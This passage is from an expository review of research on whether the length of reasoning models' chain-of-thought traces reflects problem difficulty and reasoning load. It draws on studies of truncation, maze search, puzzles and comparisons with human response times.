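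The probe could also decode the answer earlier in the trace in larger models. In the distilled 1.5B model, its accuracy started near chance even on MMLU-Redux and improved mainly in the second half of the trace.

### A minimum number of tokens per question

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) studies the same issue by prompting models to reason in compressed forms, such as bullet points, text without spaces, only numbers, or Chinese. It proposes that each question has a token complexity, a sharp minimum number of tokens a model needs to answer it correctly.

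Suppose four questions need at least 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens to be answered correctly. A prompt that produces 300 tokens on each should get the first two right, for an accuracy of 50%. Such predictions came close to the actual accuracy of different prompts on MATH500. Almost all the prompts lay on the same curve of accuracy against length, so the number of tokens a model used seemed to matter more than how it was asked to be brief. Less capable models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, had more prompts below the curve on harder problems.

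A strict minimum length explains why accuracy falls when traces become too short, but not why it falls when they become very long. It also can't explain why appending "Wait" added more tokens than Sun and colleagues' edit of the attention heads but helped less. The single curve may hold because a model asked to be brief still chooses which steps to write, whereas appending "Wait" adds tokens without ensuring that any of them help solve the problem.

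### Removing half of a stored trace

In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a trace a model needs to write a program. They collected traces from four reasoning models and gave the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each to Qwen3-32B. Qwen then wrote the program with its reasoning mode switched off, so it couldn't produce a new trace.

The researchers also gave Qwen the complete trace and used its accuracy there as the baseline. Qwen therefore writes the program in both conditions, and only the amount of reasoning it receives differs. If the baseline were the original model's program, a drop in accuracy might come from removing text, from having a different model write the program, or simply from writing it a second time.

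The table averages the published results over the four source models. Each problem in HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro requires writing a function and then a harder one that uses it. The last row shows Qwen's accuracy with reasoning off and no trace to read.

| Part of the trace kept | HumanEval Pro | MBPP Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.1% | 68.3% |
| First 75% | 77.7% | 67.9% |
| First 50% | 76.3% | 67.2% |
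| First 25% | 73.7% | 66.9% |
| None | 71.1% | 68.1% |

Huang, Pang and colleagues found that about half of each trace can be removed without a statistically significant loss of accuracy, but their significance test was very strict. Because they corrected for 180 comparisons, a loss on HumanEval Pro could count as significant only if at least 13 of the 164 programs changed from right to wrong, a loss of about 8 percentage points if none changed the other way. Accuracy with half the trace was lower in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

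In the last row, a complete trace adds about 7 points to Qwen's accuracy on HumanEval Pro, half a trace adds about 5, and a quarter adds between 2 and 3. The first half adds more than the second, but the second still seems to contribute. On MBPP Pro, even a complete trace adds almost nothing, so there was little accuracy to lose by cutting it. On real bugs from open-source projects, accuracy never rose above 8.7%, too low for a useful comparison.

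Cutting traces where complete code first appeared was no more reliable than cutting them at the halfway point. The first method removed 31% to 46% of the text, and its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.3, depending on the source model and the test.

### Selecting, cutting and steering

Selecting the shortest of several runs, cutting off a finished trace and steering a model towards brevity can all produce a 500-token trace, but each provides evidence about a different causal question. Suppose a model usually solves an algebra problem in 2,000 tokens by multiplying everything out, but in one run out of 20 it finds a substitution that takes 500. Selecting the shortest run picks out the substitution. Cutting a typical run after 500 tokens leaves the multiplication unfinished. Steering might make the model more likely to find the substitution, or more likely to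 skip the multiplication and guess.

Selection leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so it shows only that length and correctness are correlated. Cutting shows whether the rest of a particular trace was needed, given how it began, but not whether the model could have written a shorter complete trace. Steering changes what the model writes, but it can alter content as well as length, as Sun and colleagues' vector did.

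Training is another way to intervene. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned a 32B model on 1,000 questions, using the shortest, the longest or a random one of ten traces for each question. Training on the shortest traces gave 57.9% accuracy on the competition problems, against 56.3% for random traces and 56.0% for the longest. It also made the model's traces 6% shorter than training on random ones did. The accuracy gain is small, and if the shortest training traces were also right more often, it may have come from better solutions rather than shorter ones.

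He, Zhou and colleagues penalized length directly, using the reward *y* − *L*/*L*max, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the trace length, and *L*max is the maximum length. This shortened the 1.7B model's traces on questions of every difficulty, and accuracy improved on many of the questions it had previously answered correctly 25% to 50% of the time. At least some of the length on those questions was probably reducing accuracy. In the 4B model, however, traces became shorter at first and then grew again as training continued, mainly because wrong responses got longer.

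Their own method samples 16 responses to each question and rewards short or long ones depending on whether the shorter or longer half is more accurate. It raised the 4B model's average score on four mathematics tests from 52.7% to 57.4% and cut its traces from 11,078 tokens to 6,907. Rewarding only correctness gave 54.8% and 7,767 tokens. Training stopped every response at 6,144 tokens, so a long trace would usually have received no reward even without an explicit penalty. The tests had a limit of 16,384 tokens, and the untrained model averaged about 13,000 on the competition problems, so some of the improvement probably comes from finishing within the limit.

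## Trace length and difficulty in mazes and puzzles

Language models write more on problems that people consider harder, which is the main reason to think that trace length measures difficulty. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 4,780 problems from American mathematics competitions, sorted into six levels using expert ratings of the competitions. Every model wrote more at the harder levels, including models that probably had no special training in long reasoning.

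The human-written solutions to these problems also got longer with difficulty. Yue and colleagues point out that the models may have learned this pattern from their training data. A model trained on many short solutions to easy problems and long solutions to hard ones could match the length of its own solution to the type of problem, whether or not it needed the extra text.

*ProBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in competitive programming, but the growth slowed where the models began to fail. The reasoning models' traces grew by about 60% from easy to medium problems, but by only 15% from medium to hard. The best model, an early version of QwQ-32B, solved 41% of the easy problems and under 3% of the medium ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models reason too little on hard problems. Their results can't confirm this, because no model solved a hard problem,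 so nobody knows how long a sufficient trace would have been.

### Counting the steps of a search

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used mazes in *Performative Thinking?* because they could count the computation each maze needs, which a human difficulty rating doesn't measure. Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls, and the task is to get from a start cell to a goal cell by moving up, down, left or right.

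They measured difficulty with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and gives each cell *n* a score:

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

*g*(*n*) is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and *h*(*n*) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. At each step, A* removes the cell with the lowest score from the list ("closes" it) and adds any free neighbours it hasn't found before ("creates" them). It stops when it closes the goal.

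In one of the paper's examples, the start is (18, 11), the goal is (15, 12), and no walls lie between them. The start has *g* = 0 and *h* = 3 + 1 = 4. A* closes it and creates its four neighbours. Two of them, (17, 11) and (18, 12), are nearer the goal and score 1 + 3 = 4, while the other two score 1 + 5 = 6. A* therefore closes (17, 11) next. The path is only four moves long, but A* needs 25 operations to find it (8 closings and 17 creations).

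Walls make the search longer because they make *h* misleading. A cell two columns from the goal may be in a dead end, which A* has to explore before it tries elsewhere. The number of operations counts exactly how much work A* does on a maze, but the same maze might be easier for another method. A person can see a way across an empty grid at a glance, whereas in the example A* closed every cell in the rectangle between start and goal.

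Palod and colleagues recorded each A* operation as five symbols, so the length of a trace is proportional to the number of operations. They generated 500,000 mazes with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to write the A* trace for each maze followed by the path. The network had 380 million parameters, started from random values and had never read human text, so it couldn't have copied human habits about length.

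### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

The model found a correct path in 80% of 1,000 new Wilson mazes. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of these experiments, reports that the model's trace lengths on such mazes had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the lengths of the A* traces, but an ordinary correlation of only 0.40. We would expect this difference if the model nearly always wrote more for harder mazes, but a few of its traces were far too long.

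Palod and colleagues then gave the model 100 problems with no obstacles between start and goal. It solved only 5, and some of its traces reached the 32,000-token limit. A Wilson maze on this grid has about 450 free cells, and A* creates and closes each one at most once, so the training traces could not have been much longer than 4,500 tokens. The model therefore wrote about seven times as much on some of the easiest problems as on any maze it had trained on.

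Valmeekam and colleagues also tested the model on mazes from other generators. They report its accuracy on each type and the accuracy of a second model trained on grids with randomly placed walls.

| Test mazes | Loops possible | Model trained on Wilson mazes | Model trained on random walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | No | 79.9% | 40.8% |
| Kruskal | No | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| Depth-first | No | 54.0% | 19.9% |
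| Drunkard's walk | Yes | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Yes | 0.0% | 56.2% |

For the Wilson-trained model on grids with random walls, both correlations between its trace length and the A* trace length fell to 0.02, and the model solved none of the mazes. Its trace length therefore didn't indicate difficulty when it failed, but the result doesn't show whether the same is true when a model solves an unfamiliar kind of maze.

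The second model is more informative because it solved some mazes of every type. Across all five types, its traces tended to be longer on harder mazes, but with many exceptions (rank correlation 0.51). Calculating the correlation for solved mazes only would show whether the exceptions are mostly mazes it failed to solve.

### Recall or a narrow procedure

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a maze resembles the training mazes, not on how much computation solving it takes. They argue that on familiar mazes the model approximately recalls training traces, and that its traces have the right length because the training traces did.

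However, the model can't be recalling whole traces. The test mazes were new, and in 97.7% of the model's correct answers on Wilson mazes, every operation in the trace was a valid A* step for that maze. A trace recalled from another maze would soon have included a move into a wall.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned a procedure that works only in mazes without loops. In such a maze, A* can reach each cell by only one route, so the only known cell it meets again is the one it just came from. In open space, it can reach a cell from several sides and has to check whether the cell is already on its list. In the example above, (17, 12) is next to both (17, 11) and (18, 12), but A* creates it only once. A model trained on Wilson mazes gets almost no practice at this check, and without the check it could list the same cells repeatedly until it reached the token limit.

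The accuracies fit this explanation. The Wilson-trained model did well on two unfamiliar types of maze without loops and failed on both types with loops, while the model trained on mazes with loops solved some without them. Counting how often the runaway traces create the same cell twice would test the explanation directly. Either way, the model's trace length depends on what it learned in training as well as on the maze.

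Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a model on the same Wilson mazes and correct paths, but gave each maze the trace of a different maze, so that a trace's length had no connection with the difficulty of its maze. This model solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on matching traces and 10.0% for one trained without traces. Writing a trace helped greatly, even when the model had been trained on traces from the wrong mazes. Perhaps the model uses the extra tokens for computation that the text doesn't describe. In that case it needs a trace, but the trace's length doesn't show how much computation the maze required.

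### Large models trained by reinforcement learning

The maze models learned trace length by imitation. Large reasoning models such as R1 are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this training doesn't teach a model to write as much as each problem requires, though in principle it could. The usual method spreads the reward for the final answer evenly over the tokens of the trace, which they say encourages longer traces whether or not the extra text helps.

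For example, if a wrong answer carries a total penalty of 1, each token is penalized 0.001 in a 1,000-token trace but only 0.0001 in a 10,000-token trace. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. It also favors short right answers, because they get more reward per token. Traces would then grow most on hard questions, where more answers are wrong, so length would increase with difficulty even if the extra tokens were useless.

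*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) provides evidence that training lengthens traces beyond what the questions need. It tracked questions that a model answered correctly in every sampled response when reinforcement learning began, and found that responses to them still got longer as training continued. The training method, GRPO, scores each response against the others to the same question, so a question with only correct responses gives no training signal. The extra length must have come from training on other questions. Responses also grew more on hard questions than on easy ones, which could mean either that the model needed more text for hard questions or that training penalized long wrong responses less than short ones.

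In the maze models, reinforcement learning didn't make the mismatched traces more relevant. The model trained on them improved from 83.3% to 99.5% on Wilson mazes, but none of the traces that accompanied its correct answers was a valid search of the maze.

The best evidence against extending the maze result to large models comes from *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 on tasks where the paper's theory predicts that the number of tokens needed grows at least linearly with input length. One of them, Majority, asks which of two symbols is more common in a sequence. GPT-5.2 was almost always right, and its reasoning tokens increased linearly with input length. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy quickly fell to chance as the inputs grew.

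The study also included tasks that models can do without written reasoning, such as finding the largest number in a list. These took far fewer reasoning tokens, and the number often levelled off as the list got longer. The growth on Majority therefore isn't just a response to longer inputs, and GPT-5.2 seems to write more when the task requires more reasoning. But these tasks are simple and regular, and the training data may have included many like them. The amount written per item also depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on inputs of 101 items, or about 80 to 90 per item, and was right only about 75% of the time on longer Majority inputs.

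Rewording a problem can change the length of the trace even when the logic stays the same. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 pairs of logically equivalent problems. The model used fewer reasoning tokens on the reworded versions than on the originals at low and medium effort, but more at high effort. On the largest problems, at high effort, it got 94% of the originals and 65% of the reworded versions right. Length is therefore not an exact measure of the number of logical steps. It might still track reasoning load, since the rewording may have made the problems harder for this model.

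### Puzzles of increasing size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested large reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *N* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *N* actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The researchers checked every move with a simulator and set a limit of 64,000 tokens.

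Each model's accuracy fell to near zero beyond some puzzle size. Traces got longer as the puzzles grew, then began to shrink near the size where accuracy collapsed, even though the models were mostly well below the token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A trace of a given length could therefore come from a fairly easy puzzle or from one far beyond the model's ability.

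The number of moves was also a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. Models got more than half their answers right on Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves, yet consistently failed on a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few solutions. This resembles Palod and colleagues' explanation for the mazes, but here nobody outside the companies that built the models can check the training data.

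Small errors that accumulate over many moves may explain the collapse in accuracy. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will solve a 5-disk puzzle (31 moves) 73% of the time, an 8-disk puzzle (255 moves) 8% of the time, and a 10-disk puzzle (1,023 moves) almost never. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiment, models had to give the first *c* moves of a 10-disk puzzle with shuffled labels, and a formula for accumulating small errors fitted the fall in accuracy as *c* increased.

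But accumulating errors can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves without a mistake on the 10-disk puzzle, but made its first mistake before move 50 on the 12-disk puzzle. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both. Accumulating errors also don't explain why the traces got shorter.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

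In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus model, Lawsen (2025) objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three people, so the models could only fail. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from a revised version of their paper. They noted that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and that the three-pair puzzle has a solution.

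Lawsen also objected that the solutions were too long to write. At ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes 40,950 tokens and a 13-disk solution 81,910, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and an 8-disk solution takes only 2,550 tokens. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no model reached the 30,000-token limit on the Tower of Hanoi, so token limits weren't the main problem there either.

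Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped by choice. One model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. Stopping by choice may explain some failures, but not early illegal moves. On the 8-disk puzzle, the first mistake typically came 40 to 50 moves into a 255-move solution.

When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, most answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The full solution has 32,767 moves, so the number of moves doesn't measure how much reasoning it takes to find a method. Models had trouble with the separate task of carrying out the method. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

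*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) interprets the shrinking traces as a sign that the models recognised that they couldn't finish. Lawsen mentions a simpler possibility, that on large puzzles models stop working through each state in the trace and go straight to the list of moves. The trace would then shrink because the model had skipped the working or moved it into the answer, as happened when Sun and colleagues steered a model towards short traces on the dance-class problem. Plotting trace length and answer length separately against puzzle size would help to distinguish giving up from moving the work into the answer.

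### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle, among them the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. Accuracy still collapsed abruptly beyond a certain puzzle size, and longer reasoning didn't reliably prevent it.

More reasoning helped in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a set of pencil-and-paper logic puzzles. GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest effort setting as with reasoning switched off, although the best models solved only 27%. At the highest setting, 35% of requests failed before returning any response. If those were the longest attempts, the average length of the completed ones would understate how much the model writes on the hardest puzzles.

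Some newer models keep writing more as puzzles get harder, even when they solve almost none of the hardest. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested four large models on puzzles that ranged from trivial to hard for people. Between the easiest and hardest puzzles, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 76.2% to zero. Average output rose from between 4,000 and 11,000 tokens, depending on the model, to between 20,000 and 61,000. Longer output did not mean a more capable model, since Kimi K2 wrote the most, while GPT-5 wrote the least and was the most accurate at every level.

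The opposite happened on very hard mathematics problems in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). The table shows the average output length of failed attempts at the easiest and hardest of four levels. The models solved few problems above the easiest level.

| Model | Easiest level (tokens) | Hardest level (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79,100 | 54,800 |
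| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101,700 | 73,900 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31,300 | 19,900 |

The models also changed strategy more often per 1,000 tokens on harder problems, so they may have dropped each approach sooner. Over all its attempts, GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 34,900 tokens at the easiest level, 51,200 at the next, and 26,900 at the hardest. This rise and fall, which Shojaee and colleagues also found in older models, occurred outside puzzles. It isn't clear what determines where the fall begins. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, output was still high at the hardest level, where accuracy was close to zero.

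### What the designs can show about reasoning load

A trace that ends in a wrong answer can't measure reasoning load. This limits what we can conclude from the hard programming problems, the mazes with loops and the largest puzzles, because the models almost always failed on them. Trace length in these cases shows how much a model writes before it stops, which may be much more or much less than a correct answer would have taken.

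Competition problems avoid this issue when models solve them at every level, as some do in HARP. But harder problems also have longer human solutions, so a correlation between length and difficulty could reflect load, habits learned from human solutions, or both. Mazes remove the human influence and give an exact count of A*'s operations, but not of the model's. The model trained on mismatched traces solved its mazes without writing out a valid A* search, so its load may have been quite different from A*'s count.

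Researchers can test large models on puzzles of controlled size, but in the Tower of Hanoi, trace length can reflect transcription as well as reasoning. A 10-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens to write out, even if the model can choose every move without deliberation. If a model drafts the list of moves in its trace, much of the growth in length with puzzle size comes from writing them out.

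The tasks in *Reasoning about Reasoning* come closest to isolating load, because GPT-5.2 answered almost perfectly and the easier tasks controlled for input length. A linear increase in trace length shows that the model writes more as the load grows, but not that it needs every token. Forcing an answer at each step, as Caldarella and colleagues did, would give the minimum sufficient budget at every input size. If that budget and the full trace grew at the same rate, length would be a fair measure of relative load on that task, even if half of each trace were unnecessary. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5.2's traces, so researchers would have to run this test on an open-weight model.

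## Trace length compared with human response times

The maze experiments measured difficulty by counting the steps of one search algorithm, but most problems have no agreed algorithm whose steps can be counted. Psychologists often measure mental effort by response time, the time a person takes to answer. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models write more on the problems that take people longer.

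The researchers used seven kinds of problem. Two were arithmetic, one with sums written in digits and the other with sums written in words. Three involved logic: syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, and working out how two things are related from their relations to a third. The others were intuitive judgements about short stories, and ARC puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers counted tokens because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on how much reasoning it does.

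Within a task, R1's trace length had an average correlation of 0.57 with human response time. Between task averages, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both. De Varda and colleagues found similar results in five other open-weight models.

R1's trace length therefore accounts for 94% of the variation in response time across tasks (0.97² ≈ 0.94) and about a third within them (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The figure across tasks comes from only seven points, and the tasks at either end differ so much that almost any measure of size would put a short sum below a grid that people have to fill in cell by cell. So the correlation within tasks is the better test of whether length increases with difficulty.

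The match also seems weaker in models distilled from a larger one, which are the kind most steering experiments use. On a similar set of tasks, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.64 for R1 (41% of the variation) but only 0.34 for distilled models (12%). The difference is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044).

The relationship also appears in tasks without a provable answer. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found that the trace lengths of three frontier models predicted how long people took to make moderation decisions. Both people and models took longer when Davidson held important variables constant, probably because that removed the easiest grounds for a decision.

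### Allowing for the length of the question

People take longer to answer a long question partly because they have to read it. A model may also write more about a long question, if only because it has more details to restate. Trace length and response time could then rise together even if neither depended on how hard the question was.

Arthur (2026) corrected for this in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation when the evidence is inconclusive. In one of the 160 items, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the right answer. Each of 120 people answered 40 items.

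Question length had a correlation of 0.669 with response time, so it accounted for about 45% of the variation. If a model's trace length had a correlation of 0.6 with question length and no other connection with response time, trace length and response time would still have a correlation of about 0.669 × 0.6 = 0.40.

Arthur therefore used partial correlations. The calculation predicts response time from question length and keeps the errors, does the same for trace length, and correlates the two sets of errors. With *x* for trace length, *y* for response time and *z* for question length, this is the same as

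*r*(*xy*, without *z*) = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²))

In the example above, a raw correlation of 0.40 would fall to zero, and one of 0.60 to about 0.33. The table shows the correlation that remained for each model, with its square in the last column.

| Model | Partial correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.552 | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 17% |
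| Qwen3-235B | 0.359 | 13% |
| R1 | 0.327 | 11% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.303 | 9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.263 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.229 | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3 (ordinary) | 0.197 | 4% |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, so question length doesn't explain the whole match. But R1's correlation was not significantly higher than DeepSeek V3's, an ordinary model that Arthur asked to think step by step. Training for long reasoning may have added little to the match on this task.

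Arthur chose abductive problems, which consist of two short stories, because their difficulty can't be inferred from their form. With syllogisms, a model might have learned that "some A are not B" usually comes with long workings, and write more whenever it saw that form. The choice partly addresses a concern Yue and colleagues raised about competition problems, that models copy the lengths of human solutions.

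However, the items may vary in ambiguity as well as difficulty. People's accuracy was 82.5% on the items that R1 answered correctly but only 47.8% on the ones it got wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. On some of these items, both explanations may be about equally good. A person would then hesitate and a model would go back and forth between the explanations, although no amount of reasoning could settle the question.

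### What a match across problems leaves open

Problems that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens, but this correlation doesn't show that a token is a unit of effort. Researchers usually correlate the logarithms of trace length and response time, so only proportional changes matter. Suppose three problems take people 2, 4 and 8 seconds. A model that writes 100, 200 and 400 tokens on them has a correlation of 1, but so does a model that writes 100, 110 and 121. The second model's trace grows by only 10% each time the human response time doubles.

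Some of the unexplained variation is noise in both trace lengths and human response times. When Arthur averaged 25 randomly sampled runs of GPT-OSS-20B instead of using one run that always chose the most likely token, the partial correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Arthur also estimated that even a perfect predictor could account for at most 86% of the variation in human response times. Trace length from a single run of GPT-OSS-120B accounted for only about 35% of this predictable variation.

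The match is weaker still on H-ARC, a set of human attempts at 400 ARC puzzles that de Varda and colleagues included in their comparison. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed these data and found rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. Rank correlations compare the order of the puzzles rather than the times themselves, so their squares, which run from under 3% to 9%, are only a rough guide to how much variation the two measures share. If the measures follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.30 means that for two randomly chosen puzzles, the one with the longer trace also takes people longer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

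H-ARC is also a poor dataset for studying reasoning load, because the models failed most of the puzzles. QwQ-32B solved 20 of 400, and R1 solved 61 of the 298 for which Wang could score its answer.

### Whether the longer attempts succeed

Two solvers can spend the most time on the same puzzles and still use that time differently. One may abandon an unpromising attempt early, while the other keeps going and fails anyway. To detect this, Wang compared the lengths of wrong and right attempts:

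*d* = (mean log length of wrong attempts − mean log length of right attempts) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the log lengths within the two groups. A positive *d* means failed attempts are longer, and a *d* of 1 means they are longer by one standard deviation. On H-ARC, *d* ranged from 1.47 to 3.13 in the four models with enough data but was −0.10 in people.

This measure mixes easy puzzles with hard ones, so Wang also fitted a regression that gives each puzzle its own baseline length and estimates how much longer or shorter correct attempts are than incorrect ones on the same puzzle. People's correct attempts lasted about 27% longer than their incorrect ones, while the models' correct traces were about 21% shorter than their incorrect ones.

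People spent longer on successful attempts at any one puzzle than on failed ones, but they also solved the easy puzzles more often and more quickly. These two effects nearly cancelled, so right and wrong attempts took about the same time across all puzzles, and *d* was close to zero.

Wang suggests that people often give up when they see little prospect of success. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people stopped early while others worked for a long time. When Wang adjusted for the number of edits, the link between success and longer attempts shrank by about half. Some of that link may arise simply because people must fill in the grid to solve an ARC puzzle but can give up without editing it.

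The models seem to carry on instead. At equal length, their failed H-ARC traces contained more phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" than their successful ones. Wang explains the contrast by the value of further work. A solver should continue as long as

expected gain from another step − cost of that step > 0

Suppose solving a puzzle is worth 10 points to someone, and another minute would raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.5 points, so they should stop if they value the minute at 0.6 points. A model trained with almost no penalty for using tokens would continue. Wang's data are consistent with this account but aren't a test of it. The reward scheme that Kambhampati and colleagues criticise, which penalises each token less in a long wrong answer, could produce the same long failures without the model weighing expected gain against extra length.

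Evidence from chess supports the human half of the explanation. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where further thought was more useful. This pattern was more pronounced in stronger players. If people ration their thinking in this way, response time isn't a pure measure of difficulty either. A person may answer quickly because a problem is easy or because it looks hopeless.

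The model data are limited because each model attempted each puzzle only once. The regression therefore compares different models on the same puzzle, not long and short attempts by one model. Experiments with repeated runs, such as those of Hassid and colleagues, are better evidence that a model's longer attempts at a question tend to fail.

The opposite signs also don't appear on every task. On INTUIT, the set of intuitive judgements, the estimates had the same signs as on H-ARC, though the human estimate was not significant. On Cortes, a set of relational problems, right attempts were longer than wrong ones for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, but the models' result reversed in a joint analysis.

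The reversal probably comes from the baselines. Human attempts far outnumber model attempts in the joint analysis, so each problem's baseline mostly reflects how long people took. If a problem is easy for people but hard for models, its baseline is low, and the models' long failed attempts look excessive. Each model also made only five to eight errors on Cortes, so neither result is secure.

### Changing the effort setting

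Many reasoning models have an effort setting that lets a user ask for more or less reasoning. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) used this setting in GPT-OSS-120B to challenge de Varda and colleagues. Accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks across five conditions, including one with no trace. They argue that shortening the trace should have lowered accuracy if trace length reflected the work a problem requires. Like Yue and colleagues, they also worry that models copy solution lengths from their training data.

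This result weakens the link between trace length and reasoning load, but it doesn't undermine the correlation between trace length and human response times. If a model can answer without a trace, it didn't need a trace as long as the one it would have written. The model may have moved its working into the final answer when it had no trace, however, so it would help to count the answer's tokens too.

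Hu and Wang (2026; a different Wang), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested whether the effort setting changes how well trace length matches human response times. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six of the original tasks, leaving out ARC. On arithmetic, the average trace was almost the same length at every setting. Average length changed more on the logic and relational tasks, but the change was still small compared with the differences between tasks.

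The correlation between trace length and human response times also hardly changed with the effort setting. Within tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and their average was nearly identical at all three settings. Across the six tasks, the correlation was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit on length, and that models learn in training how to divide their tokens among problems.

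But a setting that barely changes the traces could hardly change how their length correlates with human response times. Hu and Wang warn of this when they describe their method, and their statistical tests were inconclusive, favouring "no change" by only about 2.4 to 1. Even a setting that worked well might have left the correlation unchanged. If high effort doubled the length of every trace, it would add the same amount to the logarithm of each length, and the correlation would stay the same. The test can only detect a setting that lengthens some traces proportionally more than others.

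Vankov and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote about as much for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, although people took longer over the two-digit ones. That comparison used only 12 problems. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder versions of many more arithmetic problems, varying the operation, the number of digits, the number of terms and whether the sum required carrying. Traces were longer for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. The pattern is consistent, although the 48 comparisons amount to little more than 16 separate tests, because each one was repeated at three effort settings that produced nearly the same traces.

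Carrying slowed people down noticeably when the numbers were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. Similarly, GPT-OSS-120B wrote significantly more for problems with carrying only when the numbers were in digits. A general habit of writing more for problems that look hard would probably not produce such a specific match. Training on human solutions might produce it, if those solutions spell out carrying mainly when they use digits.

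Effort settings have much larger effects in some other models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, a study of agents making a series of choices, reports that GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium. The ratios are high partly because the model writes very little at minimal effort. On difficult science questions, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort raised reasoning's share of the cost from 76.7% to 85.5%. If the other costs stayed the same, the model wrote about 1.8 times as much reasoning, for a small gain in accuracy. The weak effect Hu and Wang found may therefore be specific to the GPT-OSS models or to fairly easy tasks. Arthur found that higher effort did improve accuracy on the hardest third of the abductive problems.

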